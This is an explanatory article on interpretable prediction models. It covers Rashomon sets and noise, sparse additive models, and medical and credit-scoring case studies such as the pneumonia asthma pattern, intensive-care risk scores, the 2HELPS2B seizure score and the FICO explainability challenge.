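The reverse didn't always hold, since all five methods sometimes did equally well even though the measured ratio was small. Semenova and colleagues still suggest running several standard methods first and looking for a simpler model if they tie. This is sensible, but if logistic regression is among the tied methods, the analyst already has a fairly simple model. The theory is more useful for explaining such ties than for predicting them.

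### How noise helps

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that many datasets have large Rashomon sets because of noise, meaning that people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years may depend on whether they happen to find a job, which no database can record in advance.

Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of patients and another about 15%. If chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the first model's error becomes

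0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%

and the second's becomes 29%. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so with a tolerance of four points the second model now counts as good. The gap is also harder to detect. In a test on 1,000 patients, the first model's measured error would typically be off by about 0.9 points before the noise and 1.4 points after it.

A complicated model fits the noise in its training data and does worse on new cases. An analyst who notices this in cross-validation switches to a simpler class of models. A larger share of the models in that class perform well, so an even simpler model is more likely to do well too.

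Semenova and colleagues tested parts of this chain. When they added noise to four real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower trees. On 12 datasets, they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes and listed every good sparse tree, and the number of these trees rose on average. Simpler model classes had higher Rashomon ratios on all 19 datasets they examined.

Noise also helps explain why a simple model can match a black box's accuracy but not imitate its predictions. A black box's outputs contain no noise, since the same inputs always give the same prediction. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a real trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when the task is to copy an already chosen model. A bank may be able to replace its black box with a 19-step GAM that predicts defaults equally well, even if no 19-step GAM can explain the black box.

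### Where the argument weakens

None of this proves that a particular hospital's data has a good small model. Semenova and colleagues say that their link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. For classification, they define loss as the share of wrong predictions, and they don't know how far their results extend to other losses. Under the exponential loss, which the faster version of FastSparse uses, a single misclassified outlier could largely determine which models count as good.

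Noise also matters less with more data. A lender with 10 million loans can detect patterns it would miss with 10,000, so a complicated model may predict better than a small one even though individual defaults are just as unpredictable. Rudin's claim that neural networks haven't made a dent in many noisy problems "because they can't" is too strong, since the tabular foundation models that now lead on most of TabArena's datasets are neural networks.

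The covering condition fails for plain GAMs when features interact strongly. If two drugs are dangerous only when taken together, the Rashomon set might contain thousands of trees but no GAM without a pairwise term.

It is even harder for a small model to match a large one on images and text. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so there is little noise to obscure a complicated model's advantage, and Rudin accepts that very large networks dominate these fields. But simple models can still do well on some low-noise data. Almost any method can read the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, because the digits look so different from one another.

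### Measuring the price

Other researchers assume that simpler models are usually less accurate, and try to measure the difference. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) find the most accurate model at each level of interpretability. These models form a Pareto front, where improving accuracy means giving up some interpretability. The researchers measure interpretability by how a person would build the model in small steps, and favor models that need few steps and whose intermediate versions are reasonably accurate.

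Their example predicts average test scores at California schools. It starts with a linear model that uses only the share of pupils who get subsidized lunches:

| Step | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Subsidized lunches only | 0.122 |
| Add average income in the district | 0.122 |
| Adjust the coefficient for lunches | 0.117 |
| Add the share of pupils learning English | 0.099 |
| Add spending per pupil | 0.097 |
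| Best linear model with all ten inputs | 0.095 |

An error of 1 means predicting no better than the overall average. Stopping at one input adds 0.027 to the error, while stopping at four adds just 0.002. The first step doesn't reduce the error, but later steps build on it, so a program that accepted only steps that gave an immediate gain would miss this sequence.

The two views are compatible. A larger class that includes all the simple models can always fit the training data at least as well as they can, but by the Rashomon argument, the gap in accuracy should be small for noisy tables, or even zero on new data. The size of the gap also depends on which models count as simple. Rudin suspects that Breiman saw a large gap because he was thinking of linear models and of CART, his own 1984 program, which builds trees by rules of thumb and often misses the best ones.

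### Mapping the good GAMs

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, show how to describe the Rashomon set for sparse GAMs. A program can't list every good model, because coefficients can change by tiny amounts, which makes the set infinite. Their method first fixes the support, which here means where the steps in each staircase go. It then calculates how far the coefficients can move before the loss exceeds the tolerance.

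With one coefficient this is easy. Suppose the best value for "age 65 or over" is 0.8, and moving it by Δw raises the total loss by

½ × 200 × (Δw)²

If the tolerance is 1, (Δw)² can be at most 0.01, so the coefficient can move by 0.1 either way. Every value from 0.7 to 0.9 gives a good model.

With two coefficients, the good values form an ellipse. Suppose the age staircase instead has a step of 0.6 at 65 and another of 0.2 at 67. If the first step changes by a and the second by b, the loss might rise by

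½ × [10a² + 190(a + b)²]

The first term comes from patients aged 65 and 66, who get only the first step, and the second comes from patients aged 67 and over, who get both. Few patients are 65 or 66, so the first step can rise by 0.44 if the second falls by the same amount, but the two steps can rise together by no more than about 0.05. The ellipse is therefore long and thin.

With more coefficients, the shape is an ellipsoid. The real loss is only approximately quadratic, so the program starts from this approximation and adjusts the ellipsoid to be as large as possible. It tests random models from inside the ellipsoid and adds a penalty when any exceed the tolerance.

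To explore other supports, the program slices the existing ellipsoid. Removing the step at 67 means setting b to −0.2. The loss is then lowest when the remaining step is 0.79, where it has risen by 0.19, and the remaining tolerance allows values from 0.70 to 0.88. Each slice took less than a thousandth of a second in most tests, while fitting a new ellipsoid took roughly 300 to 1,100 seconds. The two methods gave similar results when the new model had nearly as many steps as the original. But when Zhong and colleagues removed 30% of the steps from a model of deaths in intensive care, all 10,000 slices they tried were empty.

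The ellipsoid also leaves out some good models. For the intensive-care data, it would have to be about 11% larger in every direction to reach past the edge of the real set. With 30 coefficients, that increase would multiply the volume by more than 20.

Models in the set don't all predict equally well on new data, particularly if the tolerance is generous. The table shows the AUC of the best-fitting model and the average for random models from the ellipsoid:

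| Data | Best fit | Loss up to 1% higher | Loss up to 10% higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 0.748 | 0.742 | 0.704 |
| FICO | 0.792 | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| Diabetes | 0.819 | 0.818 | 0.814 |
| Intensive care | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.784 |

### What the map is for

One use of the ellipsoid is to find out how important an input must be. Zhong and colleagues measure importance by the average size of an input's contribution, and search the ellipsoid for the models that rely on the input least and most. In data on 768 women, blood glucose was the most important predictor of diabetes even at its lowest importance. This is stronger evidence than a ranking from one model, which might rely on glucose instead of a similar input by chance.

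The range applies only to the class of models that the analyst searched. On the FICO data, the two inputs that every good sparse GAM relied on most were the outside risk estimate and the time since the last credit inquiry. Yet the two-layer additive model in the earlier table barely used the outside risk estimate. The time since the last inquiry is the input with the odd negative codes, and an input can matter to every good GAM because of how the data were recorded.

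The map also lets experts impose a rule without retraining. In the diabetes model, the shape function for blood pressure jumped at about 60. When Zhong and colleagues required that the curve never rise, the program took 0.04 seconds to find a good model that met this requirement. This shows that a curve that never rises fits the data, but a doctor would still have to decide whether it makes medical sense.

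Experts can also redraw a curve by hand. If the resulting model is outside the ellipsoid, the edit would reduce accuracy too much, and within a few thousandths of a second the program returns the closest model inside. Zhong and colleagues tried to remove the blood-pressure jump in two ways, by raising the left step and by flattening both steps to the same level. Both edits produced models outside the ellipsoid, and the closest good model still had a small jump each time.

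The last use is to check whether a sudden jump in a curve is necessary. In the intensive-care model, the curve for a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood had a deep drop. Of 10,000 good models drawn from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had the drop, but some of the others jumped upwards at the same place. Only 0.012% of the cases, or about three of the 24,508 patients, were in that part of the curve, so it could take almost any shape there without changing the loss much.

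Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the drop to filling in missing measurements with the average. All the models learned from the same altered records, so a pattern that most of them share can still come from an error in the data, and the 70% figure isn't the probability that the drop is real.

### When good models disagree about a person

Two models that are each right about 72% of applicants can agree about everyone, but if they never make the same mistake, they disagree about 56%. At 98% accuracy, they could disagree about at most 4%. Noise lowers accuracy, so it makes disagreement more likely, and it also makes simple models more competitive. As Semenova and colleagues added noise, the average disagreement between good trees rose on most of their datasets, though not on FICO, which was probably noisy already.

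Suppose the hospital using the two-step model flags anyone whose risk is above 50%. A 66-year-old with creatinine of 1.8 and a breathing rate of 25 has a score of −2.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.4, or a risk of 40%. Raising the step at 65 by 0.44 and lowering the one at 67 by the same amount gives another good model, in which this patient's risk is 51%. Only the second model flags the patient, and the difference in loss between the two is too small to determine which is right.

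Someone has to choose between the models, and here there is a good reason to reject the second, because it gives patients of 67 a lower risk than otherwise identical patients of 66. If the hospital requires that predicted risk never fall with age, no model in the ellipse that meets this requirement gives this patient a risk above 47%. In other cases, one model might be preferred because it avoids an expensive test or treats two groups of applicants more equally. If there is no such reason to prefer one model, the hospital could report the range of predictions and ask a doctor to look at the patient.

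Organizations that use black boxes face the same choice, often without knowing it. Rudin and colleagues cite work on medical images and health records in which changing only the random seed, the number that starts off the training program's random choices, could greatly change how the final model behaved. When an organization trains only one model, the outcomes for some people depend on the seed. With a map of the good models, an analyst can instead look for a fairer one that is about as accurate. If there is one, a lender can't defend its existing model as necessary for accuracy.

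## What does the evidence from medicine show?

In the mid-1990s, an American research project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients and used logistic regression instead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

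Another program in the project learned if-then rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The data supported this rule because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

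The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma input. But they couldn't tell what else might need correcting, so they rejected the networks. For example, if doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

### What the additive model exposed

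Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone looking at the asthma graph could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk. A doctor could remove the graph or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Each graph's average contribution is zero, so removing one doesn't push the predictions up or down overall.

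The graphs also suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, perhaps because these patients also got care sooner. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that heart disease also appeared to lower the risk, and that the old rule program had learned nothing about chest pain or heart disease. These patterns are better evidence for readable models than the asthma pattern is, because the researchers already knew to look for asthma.

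The heart rate graph showed a different problem. Risk was high at very low and very high rates, but the model didn't distinguish between rates from 40 to 120. The dataset had no heart rates in that range. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal.

The additive models were also accurate. The second column of this table is for a newer task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home:

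| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, about 470 of whom died if its death rate matched that of the full dataset. Each AUC is therefore uncertain by about ±0.02, and the order of the top few models could be due to chance. The table also omits the neural network, the model rejected in the original project. The network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, while the GA2M beat it by 0.014, so the GA2M may perform slightly worse than the network.

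Neither GA2M was sparse. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, which a doctor could read in an afternoon, but the readmission model had more than 4,000. From these, Caruana and colleagues listed only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. Such a list looks much like a SHAP chart, but its numbers are the values of the model's own terms.

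### What the asthma case proves

The case shows that testing a model on stored records can miss a dangerous mistake. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that gave asthmatics a low risk predicted their outcomes well. Correcting the model would even worsen its test results, because it would predict a higher risk for asthmatics, who mostly survived. Few asthmatics went without intensive care, so the data can't show how high their risk would be without it, and a doctor has to supply that number.

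Anyone who could run the neural network could have found the asthma pattern by switching the asthma entry, and could have checked the other 45 inputs the same way, so the example doesn't prove that only a readable model can expose the mistake. The additive model does make this check much easier, and the analyst doesn't have to guess which combinations of inputs to try.

People often misreport the asthma case as a black box's mistake. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), for instance, say in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that it showed that a black-box model had wrongly learned that asthma patients were at lower risk. But the models known to have learned the pattern were the rules, the logistic regression and the GA2M, all of which people can read. Being readable didn't stop them from learning it, and could protect patients only if someone inspected the models.

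Whether the pattern is a mistake also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know what will happen to asthmatics who get the usual care, and the unedited model predicts that correctly.

### Scores for intensive care

Intensive-care units have used points-based scores to predict mortality since the early 1980s, which makes them a good place to test sparse models. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) built new scores with GroupFasterRisk, an extension of FasterRisk. GroupFasterRisk lets users limit the number of inputs as well as the number of steps, and can require that an input's points only rise or only fall as the input increases.

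They trained the scores on 30,238 patients from one Boston hospital, admitted between 2001 and 2012. They then tested them on roughly a hundred thousand patients from other American hospitals, admitted in 2014 and 2015. OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE IVa are established scores:

| Score | Inputs | AUC, Boston | AUC, other hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
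| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | Not available | 0.873 |

The new scores beat the established ones of similar length, and with 40 inputs they came within 0.01 of a score that needs 142. Zhu and colleagues couldn't calculate APACHE for the Boston patients because the records lacked the admission diagnoses it requires. Every score they could test in both places did better at the other hospitals, probably because the patients differed. The Boston data excluded stays of less than a day, while the other data included stays as short as four hours.

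On the 15-input card, a patient with 46 points has an 8.6% risk of dying. Blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that rises when the kidneys fail, adds no points if it is 15 or below and 7 points if it is above 64. If the same patient's level were above 64 instead of 15 or below, the score would be 53 points and the risk 18.2%.

The new scores were also better calibrated. At the other hospitals, the 15-input score predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths among women and about 4% too few among men. In both groups, SAPS II predicted nearly twice as many deaths as occurred, and APACHE IVa predicted over 20% too many. But SAPS II dates from 1993, and a hospital could correct much of its error by adjusting the constant, without changing any of the points. The calibration results are therefore a better argument for updating old scores than for building scores in a new way.

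Zhu and colleagues say their scores are as accurate as black boxes, which is a slight overstatement because random forests had the highest AUC in their comparisons. However, the random forests used about a million parameters, while EBMs used about a thousand and GroupFasterRisk used at most 82. AutoScore, another program that makes short scores, was substantially less accurate.

### A seizure score in use

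Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so doctors look for them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Monitoring a patient for days is expensive and uncomfortable, and it ties up equipment that another patient might need. The 2HELPS2B score estimates which patients need this monitoring.

The score has six inputs. According to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, one is the patient's history of seizures and the other five are patterns in the EEG. One of the patterns counts for two points and everything else for one, so the maximum is seven. QxMD's *2HELPS2B Score*, a page for clinicians, gives the risk of a seizure within 72 hours and the recommended length of monitoring:

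| Score | Risk of seizure | Monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 12% | 12 hours |
| 2 | 27% | 24 hours |
| 3 | 50% | 24 hours |
| 4 | 73% | 24 hours |
| 5 | 88% | 24 hours |
| 6 or 7 | Over 95% | 24 hours |

The log-odds of these risks equal the score minus 3, so a score of 2 gives log-odds of −1, or a 27% risk. A doctor who remembers that a score of 3 means a 50% risk can reconstruct the whole table.

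Aaron Struck of the University of Wisconsin and colleagues developed the score from 5,427 EEGs of 4,772 patients. Medical Xpress' *2HELPS2B model identifies seizure risk in critically ill* (2017) reports an AUC of 0.819 and an average calibration error of 2.7%. Struck told The Hospitalist that the calibration figure mattered more because it means the actual seizure rate in each risk group was on average within 2.7% of the prediction. This priority makes sense because doctors use the predicted risk to decide when to stop monitoring.

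A separate study, *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction*, then tested the score on 2,111 other patients from several hospitals, half of whom had at least 48 hours of monitoring. The monitoring times come from this study and are meant to keep the risk of missing a seizure below 5%. The published version, *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* by Tabaeizadeh, Gaspard and colleagues, concludes that one hour is enough for patients with no earlier seizures and no suspicious patterns in that hour. It recommends at least 24 hours for anyone who scores 2 or more.

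Hospitals have begun to use the 2HELPS2B score routinely. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (2025) describes a three-site hospital system that added it to its EEG reports. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (2026) examined whether the score also predicts death or a failure to wake up, which it wasn't designed to do, but the findings don't justify using it alone for that purpose.

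### When a test result is missing

EEG patterns and blood test results are available only if someone ordered the test. The usual remedy for a missing result is imputation, which fills in a guess based on the patient's other data. This makes an additive model harder to read. If a program guesses creatinine from age and blood pressure, the creatinine graph also depends on age and blood pressure whenever the result is missing.

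McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values*, instead treat the gap as information. Their model, M-GAM, adds two kinds of term to a GAM. One applies whenever a result is missing, and the other adjusts another input's shape function when it is missing. For creatinine in the invented hospital model, with one adjustment for age, the new terms are

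β × [creatinine missing] + α × [creatinine missing and age 65 or over]

A missing creatinine value doesn't count as 1.5 or over, so the score doesn't include the 0.6 added for a high result. Suppose β is −0.3 and α is +0.4. A 40-year-old with normal breathing and normal creatinine has a score of −2.0 and a risk of 12%. Without a creatinine result, the score is −2.3 and the risk is 9%, perhaps because doctors don't test young patients who look well. For a 70-year-old, the risk is 23% with a normal result, 35% with a high result and 25% with no result.

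With 30 inputs and 20 thresholds each, a plain GAM has 600 threshold features to choose from, while an M-GAM has 18,030 possible terms. McTavish and colleagues therefore use the same ℓ0 penalty and exponential loss as FastSparse, so that the model keeps only the useful terms.

They also prove that even perfect imputation can make predictions worse. Suppose doctors skip a test when a patient looks healthy in a way that no other input records. Filling in every missing result correctly would erase the only record of the doctors' impression.

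M-GAM predicted substantially better than models with imputation when the researchers deleted extra values from real datasets in a pattern that depended on the other data. When the datasets had only their original gaps, M-GAM just matched imputation. A hospital's data has gaps like these original ones, so the hospital should expect M-GAM to produce a shorter and clearer model, but not a more accurate one. M-GAM also trained much faster than methods that fill in each gap several times.

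A term for missing results has the same weakness as the asthma rule, because it reflects what doctors did. The pneumonia model assigned a lower risk to patients without a blood urea nitrogen result, apparently because doctors didn't order the test for people who seemed healthy. If the hospital later ran short of test kits, sick patients who weren't tested would also have their predicted risk lowered. With an M-GAM, a doctor can at least see the term and remove it.

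### The comparison that researchers leave out

Many medical studies compare a black box with logistic regression but not with a GAM. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) used 415,231 admissions to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.696, LightGBM 0.689 and logistic regression 0.675. Adisa then used SHAP to explain LightGBM.

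The gap of 0.021 between XGBoost and logistic regression might come from curved effects of individual variables, which a GAM can fit, or from interactions between variables, which a plain GAM can't. The study's results are consistent with either explanation. In Caruana and colleagues' readmission data, a GAM without interactions closed 87% of the gap between logistic regression and boosting. If the same happened here, a GAM would reach about 0.693, only about 0.003 below XGBoost.

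The probabilities are a bigger problem than the AUC. Adisa reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a readmission, 0 for none), so lower is better. Since 18% of patients returned, predicting 18% for everyone would score 0.148. LightGBM barely improved on that, at 0.146, while XGBoost and logistic regression did worse, at 0.217 and 0.224. A likely cause is that the training gave extra weight to readmitted patients, which raises the predicted risks. A nurse who saw one of XGBoost's probabilities, with or without a SHAP chart, would probably overestimate the patient's risk.

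The explanations also offer less guidance for patient care than claimed. Adisa suggests that a patient flagged for high creatinine could be referred to a kidney specialist, but the data included no laboratory results. The most important input by far was the number of admissions in the past year, which doctors cannot change.

### Turning a black box into a chart

*Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach between explaining a black box and avoiding one. Its program, PRiSM, makes a nomogram from a trained black box and then discards the black box. A nomogram is a printed chart that gives points for each input and converts the total into a risk.

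To find the effect of being 70, PRiSM sets every patient's age to 70, runs the black box on all of them and averages the log-odds. Subtracting the overall average gives the height of the age curve at 70. PRiSM repeats this for other ages, other inputs and pairs of inputs. A lasso then selects which curves to keep and how to weight them. The lasso predicts actual deaths rather than the black box's output, so the chart is a separate model that doesn't have to match the black box.

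Pigot and colleagues tested this by predicting which of 50,356 adults who had heart transplants in the United States would die within a year. They trained on transplants from 2000 to 2016, tuned on those from 2017 to 2019 and tested on 9,255 from 2020 to 2022. This was a harder test than a random split because patients changed a great deal over that time. For example, the share in intensive care before the operation rose from 30% in the training data to 55% in the test data.

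They made a full chart and a short one from each of five models. For the short charts, a small neural network relearned the curves. The number of terms is in brackets:

| Original model | AUC, original | AUC, full chart | AUC, short chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMPACT, a published score | 0.619 | 0.630 (9) | 0.620 (5) |
| Logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.625 (21) | 0.625 (9) |
| Neural network | 0.645 | 0.646 (30) | 0.641 (10) |
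| Random forest | 0.642 | 0.641 (22) | 0.624 (8) |
| XGBoost | 0.646 | 0.644 (26) | 0.646 (11) |

To pass, a chart had to keep, with 95% confidence, more than 90% of the amount by which the original model's AUC exceeded 0.5. For XGBoost, that meant an AUC above 0.631. All five full charts passed, but among the short charts, only those from logistic regression and XGBoost did. Without the relearned curves, no short chart passed.

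The charts were generally no worse calibrated than the original models. XGBoost predicted 14% more deaths than occurred, and its short chart predicted 11% more. IMPACT predicted 56% more deaths than occurred, and its full chart predicted 16% more.

The same study also tested additive models trained directly on the outcome. An EBM had an AUC of 0.647 and a GAM with smooth curves had 0.645, so both matched XGBoost. A neural additive model did clearly worse, at 0.615, no better than logistic regression. The short chart from the random forest also did worse, with an AUC 0.023 below the EBM's.

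These results weaken the case for starting with a black box. PRiSM needs patient records with known outcomes, and anyone who has those can train a GAM directly. Its main advantage is a shorter model, because the 11-term chart did about as well as an EBM with 42 terms. But Pigot and colleagues didn't test a sparse GAM such as FastSparse, which might have produced a short model without starting from a black box. The additive models also benefited from a black box, since the researchers had used boosted trees and SHAP to narrow 56 candidate inputs to 22.

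No model did well on this task, and every model's AUC was 0.030 to 0.069 lower for Black patients than for white patients. The readable models had this gap too, so making a model readable won't fix it. Pigot and colleagues suspect that the inputs and the patient data are the cause.

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an opaque model to build a readable one. A large language model writes a program of explicit rules, such as "age 65 or over and systolic blood pressure below 90", and revises the program based on its errors. The finished program is ordinary code that a person can check. Xu, Yang and colleagues report accuracy comparable to leading methods, with the clearest advantages on small datasets and rare outcomes. The rules can combine several inputs, but a doctor has to follow the program's logic instead of reading one graph at a time.

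### Scans, signals and notes

All these comparisons used tabular data. An additive model needs inputs that mean something individually, and the brightness of one pixel in a chest x-ray means almost nothing without the pixels around it. The pneumonia dataset didn't have this problem because someone had already read the x-rays and recorded findings such as a collapsed lung. 2HELPS2B also depends on a person who can recognize EEG patterns. The score is easy to check, but it can't correct that person's mistakes or use a pattern that nobody has named.

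A neural network has the advantage of working directly from the image, but it can learn the wrong thing, as the network that picked up on the word "portable" in chest x-rays did. A hospital could use a network to read the scan and feed its finding into a GAM, but that finding would still come from a black box.

Sparse additive models also have difficulty with signals that change over time. GroupFasterRisk uses the lowest and highest values from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. A patient whose blood pressure falls from 120 to 80 gets the same blood pressure points as one whose pressure rises from 80 to 120, although the first is getting worse and the second is recovering. An analyst could add the direction of change as an input, but a network trained on the full recording might learn it without anyone having to think of it.

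Programs can summarize doctors' notes as counts of drugs or diagnoses, as in Caruana and colleagues' readmission data, but this produces thousands of inputs and loses much of the meaning. For example, "no sign of cancer" and "cancer has spread" would each add one to a count of cancer mentions.

### Does a better prediction help patients?

A model that predicts well on stored records may not help patients. The studies of GroupFasterRisk, readmission and heart transplants all used records of patients whose treatment was over. None tested whether doctors made better decisions when they saw the predictions. Adisa calls for further studies to find out, as do Pigot and colleagues.

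*Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to either 30 to 48 hours of continuous EEG or two 20-minute recordings. Continuous monitoring detected more seizures and related patterns, but about the same share of patients in both groups had died after six months. A trial of this size could miss a modest effect on deaths, and it did not test ways of choosing whom to monitor.

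The result still affects what a hospital can expect from 2HELPS2B. If finding more seizures saves few lives, a more accurate score probably won't save many either. The score may instead help by shortening EEG monitoring for low-risk patients, which frees equipment for others. To measure that, a trial could assign some wards to follow the score's monitoring times and others to continue as usual, then compare hours of EEG, missed seizures and deaths.

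## What does the evidence from lending show, and what does the law require?

Lenders used readable models long before anyone offered them black boxes. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), statistical credit scoring dates from 1941. Logistic regression had become the standard method by the 1990s and remains so among regulated consumer lenders.

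A traditional scorecard divides each input into ranges and gives each range a "weight of evidence". This is the logarithm of the ratio between the share of good borrowers who fall in that range and the share of bad borrowers who do. For example, if 20% of the people who repaid and 10% of those who defaulted had held the same job for ten years, that range gets ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69. Logistic regression then multiplies each input's weight by a coefficient and adds up the results. A traditional scorecard is therefore already a GAM, with a step function for each input.

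The same work cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods, in which ensembles (combinations of many models) consistently gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. A gain of that size would be worth a lot to a bank. But a modern GAM might close much of the gap, as one did for hospital readmissions, so it is more useful to compare black boxes with modern GAMs.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, held a public contest, the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It supplied records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for a home equity line of credit, which lets owners borrow against their house as needed. Entrants had to predict from 23 credit bureau inputs whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account.

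Accounts of the contest's rules differ. Rudin, who was on the Duke University team, later wrote an article about the contest with the historian Joanna Radin. Its abstract, reproduced in the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, says the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and that one team broke the rules by submitting a readable model. FICO's announcement of the winners says only that entrants had to build accurate, explainable models.

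Like Duke's entry, the winning entry, from IBM, was readable. It consisted of two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes IBM's software, reports that these rules were right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind.

IBM's win is weak evidence about accuracy, because FICO chose the winner mainly by how well people could use the explanations. Its judges showed the explanations, without the model's predictions, to data scientists who knew the field, and measured how useful they were and how long they took to read. Two short rules have an advantage in such a test. They also sort applicants into only two groups, which is too crude for a lender that charges riskier borrowers more.

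### Duke's model

The Duke entry, which won a separate FICO Recognition Award, is the two-layer additive model that barely uses the outside risk estimate. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe how it works. They divided the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Each group has its own small GAM, which gives a probability of default from those inputs alone:

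r_k = 1/(1 + e^(−(b_k + Σ f_j(x_j))))

The second layer multiplies these ten probabilities by weights, adds them up and converts the total into a final risk:

risk = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + Σ α_k r_k)))

The shape functions are step functions. Where FICO specified that risk should only fall as an input rises, Chen and colleagues required every step to go downward. They also gave the dataset's three codes for missing information their own terms, which avoids the odd step seen in FastSparse's model.

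They then compared the model with others on ten splits of the data. They trained each standard method twice, once on the raw inputs and once on the same threshold features that their own model used:

| Model | AUC, raw inputs | AUC, threshold features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 0.763 | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
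| XGBoost | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Duke model, one layer | – | 0.805 |
| Duke model, two layers | – | 0.806 |

The best black boxes reached 0.800. Duke's lead of 0.006 is small compared with the standard deviation between splits, about 0.025, so the result is best read as a tie. Liu and colleagues got 0.796 from boosted trees on the same data, and FastSparse's 19-step model performed about as well.

Preparing the inputs made more difference than choosing the model. Threshold features raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.030 and that of XGBoost by 0.018. This supports Rudin's claim that methods perform similarly on carefully prepared data. A lender who compared the models only on raw inputs could easily reach the opposite conclusion, because there XGBoost beats logistic regression by 0.011.

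The second layer of the Duke model barely improved accuracy. The one-layer version, an ordinary GAM with the same restrictions, scored only 0.001 lower. The second layer lets a loan officer see a separate risk for each group of inputs, but it makes the model harder to follow. Each group's total passes through a curve before the final sum, so the effect of one more late payment depends on the applicant's other entries in that group.

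The FICO data also cover only applicants already selected as risky, by a rule that FICO didn't publish, and about half of them defaulted. Simple models compare better when outcomes are hard to predict, so the tie might not hold for a bank's ordinary applicants.

### Other loan data

Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, used loans from Lending Club, an American company that matched borrowers with individual lenders. They trained models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from then until the end of 2018. Splitting by date is closer to a lender's situation than splitting at random, because the economy and the borrowers can change between training and testing. With all 87 inputs, the EBM had an AUC of 0.674, XGBoost 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665.

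The EBM did nearly as well with only ten inputs, which the researchers chose by using SHAP to rank the inputs of XGBoost. Adding up to nine pairwise interactions improved the results by at most 0.4% on a measure that combines missed defaults and false alarms. A lender with data like these could leave out interactions.

Schwartz and colleagues didn't tune the models heavily, and XGBoost might have done better with more tuning. They also kept only loans that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on. Lending Club's loans ran for three or five years, so many of those made in 2018 would still have been open, and the ones that had already ended aren't typical.

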